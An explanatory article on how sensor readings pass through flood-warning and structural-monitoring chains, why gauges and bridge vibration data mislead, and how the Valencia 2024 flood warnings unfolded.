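# Limits of AI interpretation of sensor readings in flood and structural warnings

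## The steps from a sensor to a warning

Flood warning systems measure rain and rivers, estimate what the water will do next, and warn people in its path early enough for them to move. Structural health monitoring does a comparable job for bridges and dams. Permanently installed sensors record strain, tilt, vibration or water pressure, and engineers use those records to judge whether the structure is still sound. In both cases, a reading is the number a sensor reports, not the true state of the river or structure. Many problems with automated warnings start when a person or program treats the two as the same.

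Much of this work has been automatic for years without AI. Spain's river basin authorities run a network, SAIH, that tracks the main variables of their rivers in real time. When a reading passes a danger threshold, SAIH automatically notifies emergency managers, as Spain's Real Academia de Ciencias explains. The newer part is software that developers fit to past data or that writes advice in plain language.

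A flood on 29 October 2024 killed 230 people in the province of Valencia, and several groups have since started work on better forecasting. A consortium of companies and researchers is developing one of these projects, AIGUALERT, with European money, but has no product yet. Levante-EMV's *Cámaras, monitoreo de 'tweets' y avisos directos a la población* (2026) describes a platform that would combine flow sensors, video cameras, a model of the river basin, neural networks and social media posts.

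### From the river to the public

A mayor wants to know whether water will reach the houses, but most river gauges measure stage, which is just the water level at one spot above a fixed reference height, the datum. Hydrologists then usually calculate discharge, the volume of water passing per second, from stage using a rating curve, a relation they have fitted for that site.

Elche, in the neighbouring province of Alicante, set up a small chain of this sort, without AI, in September 2026. According to Onda Cero's *El Ayuntamiento de Elche instala sensores frente a inundaciones*, four radar sensors over the Vinalopó river and three ravines measure the height of the water every minute without touching it. Claudio Guilabert, the councillor responsible, said the city would know the flow in real time. But the radar measures height, so the flow has to be calculated, and Guilabert also said that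 Elche has no historical record of flows. The readings leave out the speed of the water, the debris in it and everything that happens away from those four points.

Ignacio Chalud, technical director at the engineering firm Vielca and coordinator of AIGUALERT, told Levante-EMV that cameras provide far denser information than a sensor and are easier to install. The platform would turn the video into data, but the engineers have not decided whether to send the images to emergency managers or process them inside the device. Chalud said that nobody would watch the camera live. If the device sends only the flow it has computed, nobody in the control room can look at the picture and notice mud on the lens.

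The next step is to send the reading to a control centre. In slides by the water company Global Omnium, a datalogger at each station stores the readings, and radios and repeaters transmit them. Readings can arrive late, or in bursts, or stop. If they stop and the screen keeps displaying the last value received, it looks the same as if the river were steady. Elche's sensors have a solar panel and a battery, which help in a power cut but not when the data link fails. Agencies also publish their data differently. Félix Francés, a hydraulic engineer at the Universitat Politècnica de València, complained in Antena 3's *Desarrollan un 'gemelo digital' que anticipa desbordamientos* that each one has its own access point, formats and standards. Merging these sources can keep a number but lose its unit, datum or time of measurement.

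At the control centre, software usually checks the reading next. It tests the reading against fixed limits, other sensors or physical laws, then passes, flags or removes it. A jump of two metres in a minute may be a sensor fault or the front of a flash flood, so a filter that removes it may discard the reading most needed for a warning. Even when the filter decides correctly, it often passes on the cleaned value without the reason it was cleaned.

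A model then uses the remaining readings to estimate what will happen next. PGTEC, a second Valencian system, which Francés and his colleagues presented in November 2026, runs two models. TETIS calculates the flow in each stretch of channel from rain records and weather forecasts, and HIDRIS simulates where the water would spread, how deep it would be and how fast it would move. Emergency managers get a map of the next 48 hours with the riskiest stretches coloured. The map is much easier to use than a table of readings, but it doesn't show which rain gauges had stopped reporting when the model ran unless the designers add that information. The warning threshold removes even more detail, because a river one centimetre below it and a river two metres below it both produce "no warning".

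People are involved at more than one step. In Elche, the readings go to the municipal emergency committee, which decides what to do and whether to tell the public. Forecasters often step in earlier. Eos' *Keeping Humans in the Loop Improves Flood Forecasting* reports that most real-time flood forecasting depends on an expert who interprets and adjusts the output of computer models. This expert can restore some of the information lost in earlier steps. For example, she may know that a certain gauge sticks in cold weather, but she can use that knowledge only if she can still see which gauge a reading came from.

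The last step is to condense all of this into a short phone message. AIGUALERT's team has not begun this step. Chalud called it sensitive because whoever sends such a message is responsible for it, and the messages would also have to fit with ES-Alert, Spain's national phone alert system.

Tran, Huan and colleagues, in *Reimagining How Flood Warnings Can Inform Decision-Making and Community Actions*, argue that the largest gaps in flood warning are in the last steps, getting warnings out and acting on them, not in monitoring or prediction. They rely on a review of six of this century's worst weather disasters, in which forecasts were adequate or fairly good, but people and institutions, not AI, failed at communication and response. Before Typhoon Haiyan killed more than 7,000 people in the Philippines in 2013, forecasters had predicted its landfall two days ahead, but many residents did not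 understand the term "storm surge".

The argument is persuasive for large storms but less so for a single gauge in a ravine. Two of the six disasters were heatwaves and one was a drought, and forecasters can see a typhoon coming for days. In a flash flood, the lead time (the time between a warning and the danger) can be as short as the gap left by one missing reading. In 2024 the gauge in Valencia's Poyo ravine registered the sudden rise, Levante-EMV reports, and the same flood swept away sensors in the ravines.

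### Where AI comes in

Developers use AI in this chain to forecast, spot odd readings and give advice. Each use has different inputs and outputs.

A learned model, which its developers have fitted to past data, makes the forecast. The river model described in Google Research's *Our Models* takes in rainfall, other weather data and data about the basin, and returns a forecast for the following days. It first predicts a daily depth of water averaged over the catchment, which is then converted into a flow. To use invented figures, 10 millimetres a day from a catchment of 100 square kilometres is a million cubic metres a day, or about 11.6 cubic metres per second. Forecasts depend on river gauges even when the model receives no live readings from them, because, as Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* explains, developers train river models on measurements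 from physical gauges. An old gauge error can therefore still affect forecasts after a technician has repaired the gauge.

An anomaly detector receives a stream of readings and returns a flag or a score when they differ from those its developers fitted it on. South Korea has put a system with this function into service at 37 national dams. According to the OECD's *AI-Based Dam Safety Management System Deployed Across South Korea* (2026), it uses real-time monitoring, drones and data analysis to detect anomalies, and it also recommends responses. Recommending a response requires much more than flagging an anomaly, because a crack, an unusually cold night and a failing sensor can all produce unusual readings but call for quite different responses.

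A language model takes a question, along with any readings a person or program supplies, and returns written advice. Alicante's Centre for Digital Intelligence (CENID) has proposed a similar dialogue system, described in El Español's *El CENID plantea un sistema de IA para anticipar inundaciones* (2026). It would interpret residents' requests during an emergency and tell them what to do based on their location. A language model would be the obvious way to build it, though not the only one. If a resident asks whether the road by the ravine is safe and the latest reading is low, the system may give a reassuring answer. That answer will not show that the reading is five hours old unless the designers supplied the time with the reading and required the answer to include it.

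### False alarms, missed events and a jammed gauge

A warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning without a dangerous event, and a missed event is a dangerous event with a late warning or none. Lowering the warning threshold catches more floods but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Broken instruments cause both errors whatever the threshold. Debris under a radar gauge can look like high water, and a gauge that jams at a low level keeps reporting that level as the river rises past it.

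The second case is harder for an automated adviser because the reading is ordinary. Suppose a gauge has sent 0.42 metres every minute for six hours. A quiet river would produce that record, but so would a jammed gauge in any weather. An adviser that has only these readings can't tell which it is, however capable it is.

Bayes' rule puts this exactly. In its odds form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

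The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. In this example, which uses invented figures, the claim is that a river gauge has jammed and the evidence is a flat record. One gauge in a hundred is jammed at any given time, so the odds before looking at the record are 1 to 99. A jammed gauge always gives a flat record, and a working gauge on this river gives one 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05, so a flat record leaves the probability of a jam at about 1%.

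If heavy rain has also been falling upstream for those six hours, a working gauge would stay flat perhaps 5% of the time, so the ratio becomes 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. The odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, which is surely enough to send someone to look. The reading is 0.42 metres in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rain, which the adviser could only know about from a source other than the gauge.

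### What the AI incident databases hold

A few keyword searches found no case in which an AI's misreading of sensor data led to a wrong flood or structural warning. The searches were for pages from two public databases, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They did not cover AIAAIC, a similar collection.

The nearest case is Google's Android earthquake alert system, which detects shaking with phone accelerometers. On 6 February 2023 it estimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Turkey at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Android Earthquake Alerts System Reportedly Underestimated Kahramanmaraş Earthquake*. This wrong estimate from sensor data led to a missed event. Ten million people could have had the top-level alert, which gives up to 35 seconds to find safety. TechSpot's *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023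 Turkey earthquake* says that half a million instead got a weaker notice meant for light shaking.

Whether it was an AI failure depends on the definition of AI. The OECD's *Google's Android AI System Issues Early Earthquake Alerts in Venezuela* (2026) counts the system as AI because it aggregates and analyses sensor data in real time, which plenty of conventional warning software also does. The system has done much better since. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, report 90% true positives and 99% precision in a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in 2025, though this is Google's evaluation of its own product.

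Toronto used an AI tool to predict whether bacteria made the water at its beaches unsafe. The tool's developer claimed over 90% accuracy, but the beaches stayed open on the tool's assessment on most of the days when the water was unsafe, according to the newsletter AI Snake Oil's *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* (2022). Both can be true. If one day in ten is unsafe, a tool that always predicts "safe" is right 90% of the time. City officials replied that the tool was never used alone and that a person always made the final decision, but they did not answer when asked how often that person had overruled the tool.

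AI has also done harm during floods in a way that did not involve sensors. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Causes Public Harm and Disrupts Disaster Response in China* (2026) describes people using AI tools to fabricate disaster reports, which caused panic and disrupted emergency work.

How informative the empty result is depends on how the databases collect their entries. The OECD's monitor held about 19,533 entries in early December 2026. Its software collects news events tagged with AI concepts, and language models sort them into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the OECD does not independently verify the news reports and that the entries likely cover only some of the incidents and hazards that occur.

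The monitor's classifications can be badly wrong. The OECD's *Development of AI-Based Flood Prediction and Alert System in Valencia* classifies AIGUALERT as a hazard because it "could plausibly lead to preventing or mitigating harm", which reverses the definition of a hazard. An entry about flood AI therefore doesn't prove that anything failed. A missing entry is also only weak evidence that nothing failed, because if a jammed gauge misled a model on a small river, the monitor would pick it up only if a journalist had covered the flood, found out about the gauge, and mentioned the AI.

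## How river gauges measure a flood and how they fail

A stage reading is the result of a calculation. The instrument measures pressure or times an echo, and its electronics convert that into a height above the datum using constants a technician entered at installation. If one of those constants is wrong, the reading is wrong too, but it usually looks normal.

### Pressure, radar and ultrasonic gauges

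A pressure gauge sits under the water and senses the weight of the water above it:

depth = (pressure at the sensor − air pressure) / (density of water × g)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Four metres of fresh water produce about 39 kilopascals. The calculation uses an assumed density, but muddy floodwater is denser than clean water. If it is 5% denser, the gauge reads 4.2 metres in a river 4 metres deep. Many gauges compensate for air pressure through a thin vent tube in the cable. If moisture blocks the tube, changes in air pressure affect the reading, and a storm that lowers the air pressure by 20 hectopascals makes the river appear to drop by about 20 centimetres.

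A radar gauge hangs above the river, often from a bridge. It sends a microwave pulse down and times the echo. Half of that time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to the water, and subtracting this distance from the sensor's height above the datum gives the stage. An ultrasonic gauge does the same with sound, which travels through air at about 331 metres per second at 0 °C and 343 at 20 °C. For water 4 metres below the sensor, using one of these speeds when the other is correct shifts the reading by about 14 centimetres, so ultrasonic gauges need a thermometer, which can also fail. Both types measure the distance to whatever is below them, even if it isn't the river.

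### From stage to discharge

The usual form of the rating curve is

Q = a(h − h0)^b

where Q is the discharge, h is the stage, h0 is the stage at which the flow stops, and a and b are numbers that hydrologists fit to the site. To get the points for the fit, staff go to the river at different stages and measure how fast the water is moving and how large the channel's cross-section is. They rarely manage this at the top of a flood, which is dangerous, brief and quite often at night. The upper end of the curve is therefore usually an extrapolation.

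In an invented example, staff have measured a river up to a stage of 3 metres, where the discharge is 95 cubic metres per second, and h0 is 0.5 metres. A flood then raises the stage to 6 metres. The depth above h0 has grown from 2.5 to 5.5 metres, a factor of 2.2, so the new discharge is 95 × 2.2^b. That is about 335 cubic metres per second if b = 1.6 and about 425 if b = 1.9. If the warning threshold is 400 cubic metres per second, only the curve with b = 1.9 produces a warning, even though the stage is the same in both cases and the gauge has measured it correctly.

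The measurements may not show which exponent is right. At 2.5 metres the two curves differ by only about 7%, which a hydrologist could easily attribute to measurement error. Both curves may be wrong once the river overflows its banks and spreads over fields and streets. A large flood can also scour the bed or deposit gravel on it, which makes the old curve wrong even for ordinary flows.

### What each fault looks like in the data

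Most faults leave a pattern in the record, but nearly every pattern has an innocent explanation, or a dangerous one, that looks the same.

| Fault | What the record shows | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | The same number at every interval | A steady river |
| Drift | A slow rise or fall over weeks | A wet or dry season |
| Spike | One reading far from its neighbours | The first reading of a flash flood |
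| Blockage by debris | A sudden step under a radar gauge; a sluggish response if mud clogs a pressure gauge | A real rise, or a slow one |
| Submergence | Radar or ultrasonic readings that level off or jump about near the sensor's own height | A flood holding at its peak |
| Loss of the gauge | Readings that stop, often after a steep rise | A power cut or a failed data link |
| Stale timestamp | An old reading with a new time | A steady river |
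| Wrong unit | Values wrong by a constant factor, such as 3.28 for feet read as metres | A larger or smaller river |
| Wrong datum | Values wrong by a constant amount | A higher or lower river |

Software can test for many of these faults, but a working instrument can also give a misleading reading. FloodNet NYC, a network that measures street flooding in New York, warns on its home page that readings after a recent snowstorm "likely reflect the presence of snow". A sensor that measures the distance down to the pavement gives the same reading for 20 centimetres of snow as for 20 centimetres of water. The warning has no date, so a visitor can't tell which snowstorm it refers to, and a program that takes readings straight from a data feed may never load the home page.

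### Porto Alegre's corrected flood peak

A datum error can survive for months because the readings still rise and fall when they should. In May 2024 the worst flood on record in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, knocked out the gauge at the Cais Mauá quay. *Avaliação indireta do nível máximo das águas do delta do rio Jacuí* (Germano, Lamberty and colleagues, 2024) describes how workers replaced it. They measured 158 centimetres of water over the edge of the quay and added 300 centimetres, the quay's conventional height in the city. The water was rising too fast for a proper survey, so they set an emergency gauge, a graduated staff, to 458 centimetres at the Usina do Gasômetro, more than two kilometres away. This method wrongly assumed that the water surface was level between the two places.

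The emergency gauge peaked at 5.35 metres on 5 May. Brazil's geological survey (SGB) and water agency (ANA) later corrected this to 4.17 metres above mean sea level and subtracted the same 1.18 metres from every reading since the gauge began, according to their *Monitoramento das Cheias no Rio Grande do Sul em 2024*. The levels that Germano and colleagues surveyed show roughly where the 1.18 metres came from. About 85 centimetres came from transferring the level as if the river were flat, and the other 33 from the difference between the quay's datum and mean sea level.

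The 2024 flood was no smaller than people had thought. Brasil de Fato gave the height of the city's previous record flood, in 1941, as 4.76 metres. That figure and the 2024 figure of 4.17 metres are measured from different datums, so a program that compared them would wrongly conclude that 1941 was worse. At the quay's main gate, where a plaque marks the 1941 flood, the surveyors found that the 2024 water had reached more than 40 centimetres above the plaque.

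Correcting the datum created a new risk. During the flood, officials were using 3 metres as the level at which flooding starts. If the readings are lowered by 1.18 metres but a threshold is not, the warning will come only when the water is 1.18 metres above the intended level. SGB and ANA recommended adjusting the thresholds as well. They also kept the uncorrected readings, up to August 2025, under a separate station code. This is sensible for the historical record, but a developer can now download two records of the same water that differ by more than a metre.

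### Flags, and what happens when software drops them

Agencies often flag doubtful readings. The US Geological Survey (USGS) labels new readings as provisional until its staff have reviewed them. It also uses codes for equipment failure and for ice, which can hold water back and raise the stage without any extra flow. The rating curve then converts a correct stage into an incorrect discharge.

Programs lose these flags easily. A flag is often stored in a separate column, so a program that reads only the time and the value misses it. If the flag appears in place of the value, the program may convert it to zero, making a known equipment failure look like a dry river.

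*Episodio de lluvias y avenidas del 28 de octubre* (2025), a report on the Valencia floods by the Júcar river authority (CHJ), includes a table of maximum values that gives the river Magro at Requena as 97.70 cubic metres per second, at 13:15 on 29 October 2024. An asterisk marks this figure as the last reading before the authority lost the sensor. Further down the same river, 2,016.71 cubic metres per second were entering the Forata reservoir at 18:55. Without the asterisk, a machine-learning model would take 97.70 as the peak of a modest flood.

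Six stations in the table have that asterisk, with last readings between 13:15 and 02:15 the next morning. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several sensors that are supposed to be independent. Some rain gauges also failed, and CHJ filled the gaps by interpolating from neighbouring gauges, but its table of the largest rainfall totals doesn't mark the interpolated values.

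Readers can also misinterpret missing data. According to Revista Poble's *El sensor del barranco del Poyo vuelve a estar disponible*, the lost stations disappeared from CHJ's public website, which carried a message about the problem, and the authority restored the Poyo sensor a week after the flood. By then CHJ had denied that it deleted the data to hide what it knew, according to The Olive Press' *Valencia local water authority denies it 'deleted data to hide it knew* (2024).

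### Basins with one gauge, or none

A gauge measures only the water that passes it. The Poyo ravine had one flow gauge, where the A-3 motorway crosses the ravine at Riba-roja. In the second surge on 29 October, the ungauged part of the basin added about as much water as the area upstream of the gauge, so even a perfect reading at the motorway would have left out much of the water heading for the towns below.

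Sources in the regional government told Comarcal CV that this was a key factor in the disaster. The Horteta ravine had no sensors, which they said had prevented CHJ from warning of the water that hit Torrent and Paiporta. But the gauge that did exist had recorded a dangerous rise well before the public received an alert.

### Valencia, 29 October 2024

AI played no part in the warnings that day. People decided what to do with nearly all the sensor readings. SAIH's automatic notices to emergency managers covered only rainfall, according to the Spanish government's *Respuesta del Gobierno*, a written answer to Congress in February 2025. Technicians had to validate the flow readings before e-mailing them.

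The weather agency, AEMET, issued a red warning at 7:31. At 12:02 local police in Riba-roja said over the radio that the Poyo was full from bank to bank, although it hadn't rained there for more than an hour. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana une a la causa comunicaciones de Policía* (2026) reports that recordings of the police radio messages are now part of a court case. At 12:07 CHJ e-mailed the regional emergency centre that the flow was 264 cubic metres per second and rising, and at 12:20 the centre issued an alert for the ravine.

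Even the official times need checking. MITECO's *Datos disponibles proporcionados por la Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar durante la DANA* (2024), a press note from the environment ministry, gives 12:07 as the time of the 264 reading. A separate MITECO chronology (2024) gives 12:07 as the time of the e-mail, so the reading must have been taken earlier. The press note also misprints the date of the flood as 29 November.

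The readings then fell from 120 cubic metres per second at 13:20 to 55.86 at 14:35 and 28.70 at 15:50, according to MITECO. CHJ sent e-mails about the Poyo at 13:42, 15:04 and 16:13. If they contained those three readings, each reading was between 22 and 29 minutes old when sent. The flow was roughly halving every 75 minutes, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected about 14 cubic metres per second shortly after 17:00.

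Other evidence was much more worrying than the falling gauge readings. At 13:07 the Riba-roja police reported that the ravine had overflowed completely, with people stuck in two vehicles. The water level at the gauge could still be falling then, because water that has left the channel takes time to drain. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana incorpora más audios del 29O* (2026) describes a recording of a call by the emergency centre at 15:25, in which someone said that a "súper tormenta" was over the Buñol area, near the ravine's headwaters, and that a rescue aircraft couldn't take off. That rain had yet to reach the gauge, which at 15:50 gave the lowest of the readings that the ministry lists.

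The flow rose sharply from 17:00. By 17:30 it was back at the level that had led to the noon alert, according to MITECO, but the regional authorities didn't issue another alert for the Poyo. The sensor took a reading every five minutes, and CHJ's website showed the data in real time. CHJ sent no e-mail about the Poyo between 16:13 and 18:43, although it sent three about other rivers.

At 18:55 the gauge recorded a stage of 4.899 metres, which CHJ's report converts to 2,282.90 cubic metres per second, more than eight times the flow at 17:30. Then the flood swept the sensor away. CHJ labels its figures as estimates awaiting verification, and the discharge is unlikely to be accurate to two decimal places. Staff have probably never measured a flow near that size at the site, so the figure likely comes from the extrapolated end of a rating curve. This was also the sensor's last reading, so the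 flood may have peaked higher.

Emergency staff were also dealing with other rivers. Cecopi, the committee that brings together the authorities in an emergency, met at 17:00. Around 17:18 the emergency centre began calling towns on the Magro about an imminent release of up to 1,000 cubic metres per second from the Forata dam, but many didn't answer or had no phone coverage, as Europa Press' *Concejal de Alginet al CEE el 29O ante la convocatoria* reports. But alerts were coming from the Poyo too. Marco (2026), in *Emergencias tramitó un aluvión de avisos de la cabecera del barranco*, counts about thirty in barely an hour from the start of the Cecopi meeting, about flooding in Chiva, upstream of the gauge.

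Some towns downstream acted on their own. Catarroja's council told residents on Instagram at 19:05 not to leave home or take the car, as Marco (2026) reports in *La alcaldesa de Catarroja acredita ante la jueza que alertó del peligro*. The water reached Benetússer, where no rain was falling, at about 19:31. The mayor, Eva Sanz, testified that the town's emergency plan had considered flooding from the river Turia but never from the Poyo, according to RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes* (2026).

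The regional authorities sent the ES-Alert phone message at 20:11, 76 minutes after the gauge's last reading. By then, Sanz said, her street was under a metre and a half of water. The message recommended avoiding travel. Officials had discarded an earlier draft that told people to stay at home. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana asegura que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber* (2026) reports that the investigating judge has criticised the final text for not warning people against going down to a garage or staying on the ground floor. Eleven people died in Benetússer, most of them in garages.

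### Who knew about the ravine, and where the case stands

The regional government and the two former officials under investigation say that a lack of information from state bodies made the response harder. The e-mail record partly supports them, since two and a half hours passed without a message about the Poyo. According to Crónica Económica, the judge has asked CHJ what the flows were between 16:13 and 18:42 and how it passed them on.

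The environment ministry answers that river authorities measure and share data, while the regional emergency services are responsible for alerting the public. The central government adds that Cecopi called CHJ to its 17:00 meeting, where CHJ presented SAIH's information, but it doesn't specify in its written answer which flows that information covered. Diari València's *SAIH Operator* reports that a SAIH operator testified that the central government's delegation in Valencia called her service seven times that day and the regional emergency centre never did.

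The judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, wrote in a ruling of 13 October 2026 that abundant evidence shows Cecopi knew the Poyo had overflowed, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes*. TodoAlicante's *Judge Receives Remaining Videos from Cecopi* (2025) describes a video from the meeting in which the head of Emergencies admits the ravine is what worries her most, while a technician lists the municipalities it could affect.

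These accounts conflict less than the people giving them suggest. CHJ's silence may have delayed the emergency centre by up to an hour and 43 minutes, from the start of the surge to the 18:43 e-mail. It can't explain the 88 minutes between that e-mail and the phone alert, when the reading had arrived but people still had to act on it.

The case is still under investigation, and no court has decided who, if anyone, is criminally responsible. Two people are being investigated for negligent homicide and injury: Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for justice and the interior, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. In the October ruling, the judge found "clear indications" that they could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, by doing their jobs. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that Valencia's high court refused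 in March 2026, and again in April, to investigate Carlos Mazón, who was regional president during the flood. He has since joined the proceedings with his own lawyer.

The judge had counted 234 deaths in the province by 30 November 2026, compared with the commonly quoted 230, according to Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana deniega la condición de víctima*. She was still adding recordings of emergency calls to the case in early December. Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026) reports that she has extended the investigation to 30 April 2027.

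## How bridge and dam sensors are read, and why weather can look like damage

A river gauge measures something close to what people want to know, but no instrument measures damage to a bridge or dam. Engineers infer damage from vibration, stretching, tilt and water pressure, and the weather can change all four.

### What the sensors report

An accelerometer measures acceleration, often a hundred or more times a second. Traffic and wind keep a bridge vibrating slightly, and software uses the accelerometer's readings to work out the bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates most easily. Each frequency belongs to a mode, a pattern of movement such as bending up and down or twisting. If traffic and wind barely excite a mode, the software may not find its frequency.

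A strain gauge measures how much a short piece of the structure has stretched or shortened, as a fraction of its length. Concrete expands by about 10 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so concrete that is free to expand stretches by about 200 millionths when it warms by 20 degrees. A load that stretches concrete by roughly 100 millionths can crack it. Many gauges compensate for temperature, but only for the temperature at the gauge, and the sun rarely heats a bridge evenly.

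A tiltmeter measures an angle relative to gravity. If a river washes out the ground under a bridge pier, the pier tilts. It also tilts slightly on a sunny morning, when one side warms and lengthens before the other.

A piezometer measures water pressure inside a dam or its foundation. Rising pressure may mean that a drain is blocked or that water is seeping along a new path through the dam, but it may also just mean that the reservoir has risen. In clay, the pressure can take weeks to respond to a change in reservoir level, so a reading of 150 kilopascals is hard to interpret without the reservoir levels from the preceding weeks.

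Strain gauges are precise, but they measure strain only where they are attached, so one a few metres from a crack may barely respond to it. Natural frequencies depend on the whole structure, so damage almost anywhere can change them, but usually only slightly. Dias Júnior, Finotti and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 articles in *The Trajectory of Data-Driven Structural Health Monitoring* and concluded that minor damage is often hard to detect with vibration-based methods.

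### Why a loss of stiffness is hard to see

The simplest model of a vibrating bridge is a mass on a spring:

f = (1/2π) × √(k/m)

Here f is the natural frequency, k the stiffness and m the mass. If the bridge loses 2% of its stiffness, its frequency falls to √0.98, or about 0.99, of its old value. That is a drop of only 1%, or 0.04 Hz for a bridge that vibrates at 4 Hz. A crack affects a short length of the bridge, so even a deep one may reduce the stiffness of a whole vibration mode by less than 2%.

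Extra mass also lowers the frequency, so a layer of wet snow can look like a small loss of stiffness. Cold usually raises the frequency. According to *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge*, it can do this by changing the stiffness of the material or by freezing the soil around the supports. According to *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (2022), temperature often changes a structure's vibration more than significant damage does, and the relation between temperature and vibration may no longer be linear below freezing.

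A warm spell lowers a structure's natural frequency and can look like damage, while a frost can raise it enough to hide real damage.

### The Z24 bridge

The best-known test of this problem took place on Z24, a concrete road bridge over the A1 motorway between Bern and Zürich. It dated from 1963 and had no known structural problems, but a new railway required a bridge with a longer side span. Researchers monitored Z24 for almost a year and then damaged it step by step before it was demolished at the end of 1998.

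*Towards extraction of vibration-based damage indicators* (Limongelli, Chatzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that monitored a bridge for a year. Every hour, it collected a sequence of 65,536 samples from 16 accelerometers. It also tracked the bridge's temperature in detail. Some of the accelerometers drifted and a few failed.

The researchers then lowered one of the piers, broke off concrete, and cut some of the steel tendons that held the concrete in compression. In *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, Brincker, Andersen and Zhang (2002) used conventional signal processing rather than AI to calculate the frequencies after each step. The table shows some of their results for the lowest frequency.

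| Condition of the bridge | Lowest frequency (Hz) | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before the damage tests | 3.88 | |
| Pier 20 mm lower | 3.87 | −0.3% |
| Pier 40 mm lower | 3.86 | −0.5% |
| Pier 80 mm lower | 3.76 | −3.1% |
| Pier 95 mm lower | 3.69 | −4.9% |
| Second reference measurement | 3.86 | −0.5% |
| After anchor failures, before the tendon cuts | 3.84 | −1.0% |
| After the last tendon cut | 3.83 | −1.3% |

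In the mass-and-spring model, the 4.9% drop in frequency corresponds to a stiffness loss of nearly 10%. But the first 40 millimetres of settlement, enough to worry any engineer, lowered the frequency by only half a percent.

The tendon cuts are more troubling because they show that a bridge can lose some of the steel that keeps it safe and still vibrate almost exactly as before. None of the six frequencies that Brincker and colleagues tracked changed by more than 0.7% between the last measurement before the cuts and the last one after. They explain that vibration depends on stiffness and not directly on strength, and recommend combining vibration monitoring with inspections and other measurements, such as strain on the main tendons.

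The damage tests took place over a fairly short period, so Brincker and colleagues could treat the temperature as constant. Limongelli and colleagues found that, over the full year, temperature affected the frequencies more than the damage did. The frequencies followed one line against temperature above freezing and a different line below it. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect of temperature at about 30% and of damage at about 7%, in a year when the air ranged from −9 to 36 °C. The paper gives these rough figures in passing, but they also show a larger effect from temperature.

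### Frost on a railway bridge

KW51, a 115-metre steel railway bridge near Leuven in Belgium, has become the second standard test. Researchers monitored it from October 2018 to January 2020. Between May and September 2019, workers strengthened the connections between its diagonals, deck and arches.

The frequency of one of the railway bridge's vertical bending modes rises clearly in the cold. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026) attributes this to frost in the ballast, the loose stone under the tracks. Frozen ballast presumably acts more like a slab than loose stone.

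The frequencies rise in the cold and also scatter more. *Removal of Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring through Conditional Covariances* (Neumann, Wittenberg and Gertheiss, 2026) reports that standard detectors therefore raise many more false alarms on the KW51 bridge at low temperatures.

Heat also interferes with monitoring. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) describes an overpass where the seasonal expansion of the deck made one vibration mode disappear. A detector that relied on that mode would lose one of its inputs for part of every year, even with nothing wrong with the bridge or the sensor.

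### How an anomaly detector works

Most detectors for bridges follow the same steps, whether the model inside is a straight line or a neural network.

The developer first chooses the features, which are the numbers the detector will monitor. For KW51, Neumann and colleagues used eight of the 14 available frequencies because the others were too weakly excited to track. They filled gaps in the records of those eight by drawing straight lines between neighbouring values. More features don't always help. When Limongelli and colleagues used vibration patterns, called modes, to locate the damage on Z24, they found the right place with five modes, but adding a sixth also produced two false locations at the ends of the bridge.

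A training period follows, during which the developer assumes the structure is sound. The software calculates the average of each feature, how much each one varies, and how the features vary together. The main attraction of this method is that it needs no examples of damage.

The software then removes the effect of temperature. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) did this for the Z24 bridge by modelling how each frequency varied with temperature while the bridge was undamaged. If a new value fell outside the model's confidence interval, something other than temperature had probably caused it.

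Subtracting the expected value isn't enough if the scatter also changes with the weather. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frequency has a standard deviation of 0.02 Hz around its expected value in mild weather and 0.06 Hz in frost. A deviation of 0.08 Hz is then four standard deviations on a mild day, which is alarming, but only 1.3 in frost. Neumann and colleagues let both the expected value and the expected scatter depend on temperature.

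The detector now combines the features into a single score, usually the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of new values, m is the list of expected values, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how closely the features vary together. The raised T turns the column of differences into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. With only one feature, D² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the new value and the expected value.

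The matrix matters because features usually move together. Suppose two frequencies have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above their expected values, D² is about 1, but if one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, D² is 20. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the second combination is very rare on an undamaged bridge.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold, often the value that only 0.1% of the training scores exceed. That allows a false alarm about every six weeks with hourly readings, or about once a week with readings every ten minutes. In practice false alarms come in clusters, because unusual weather usually lasts for several readings.

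Persistence helps to separate damage from the effects of weather. Limongelli and colleagues fitted a model to the first eight months of Z24 data and tracked its errors. Before the damage there were only isolated outliers, but afterwards the errors shifted and stayed shifted. Waiting for a lasting shift avoids many false alarms, but it delays the warning, and some structures fail quickly.

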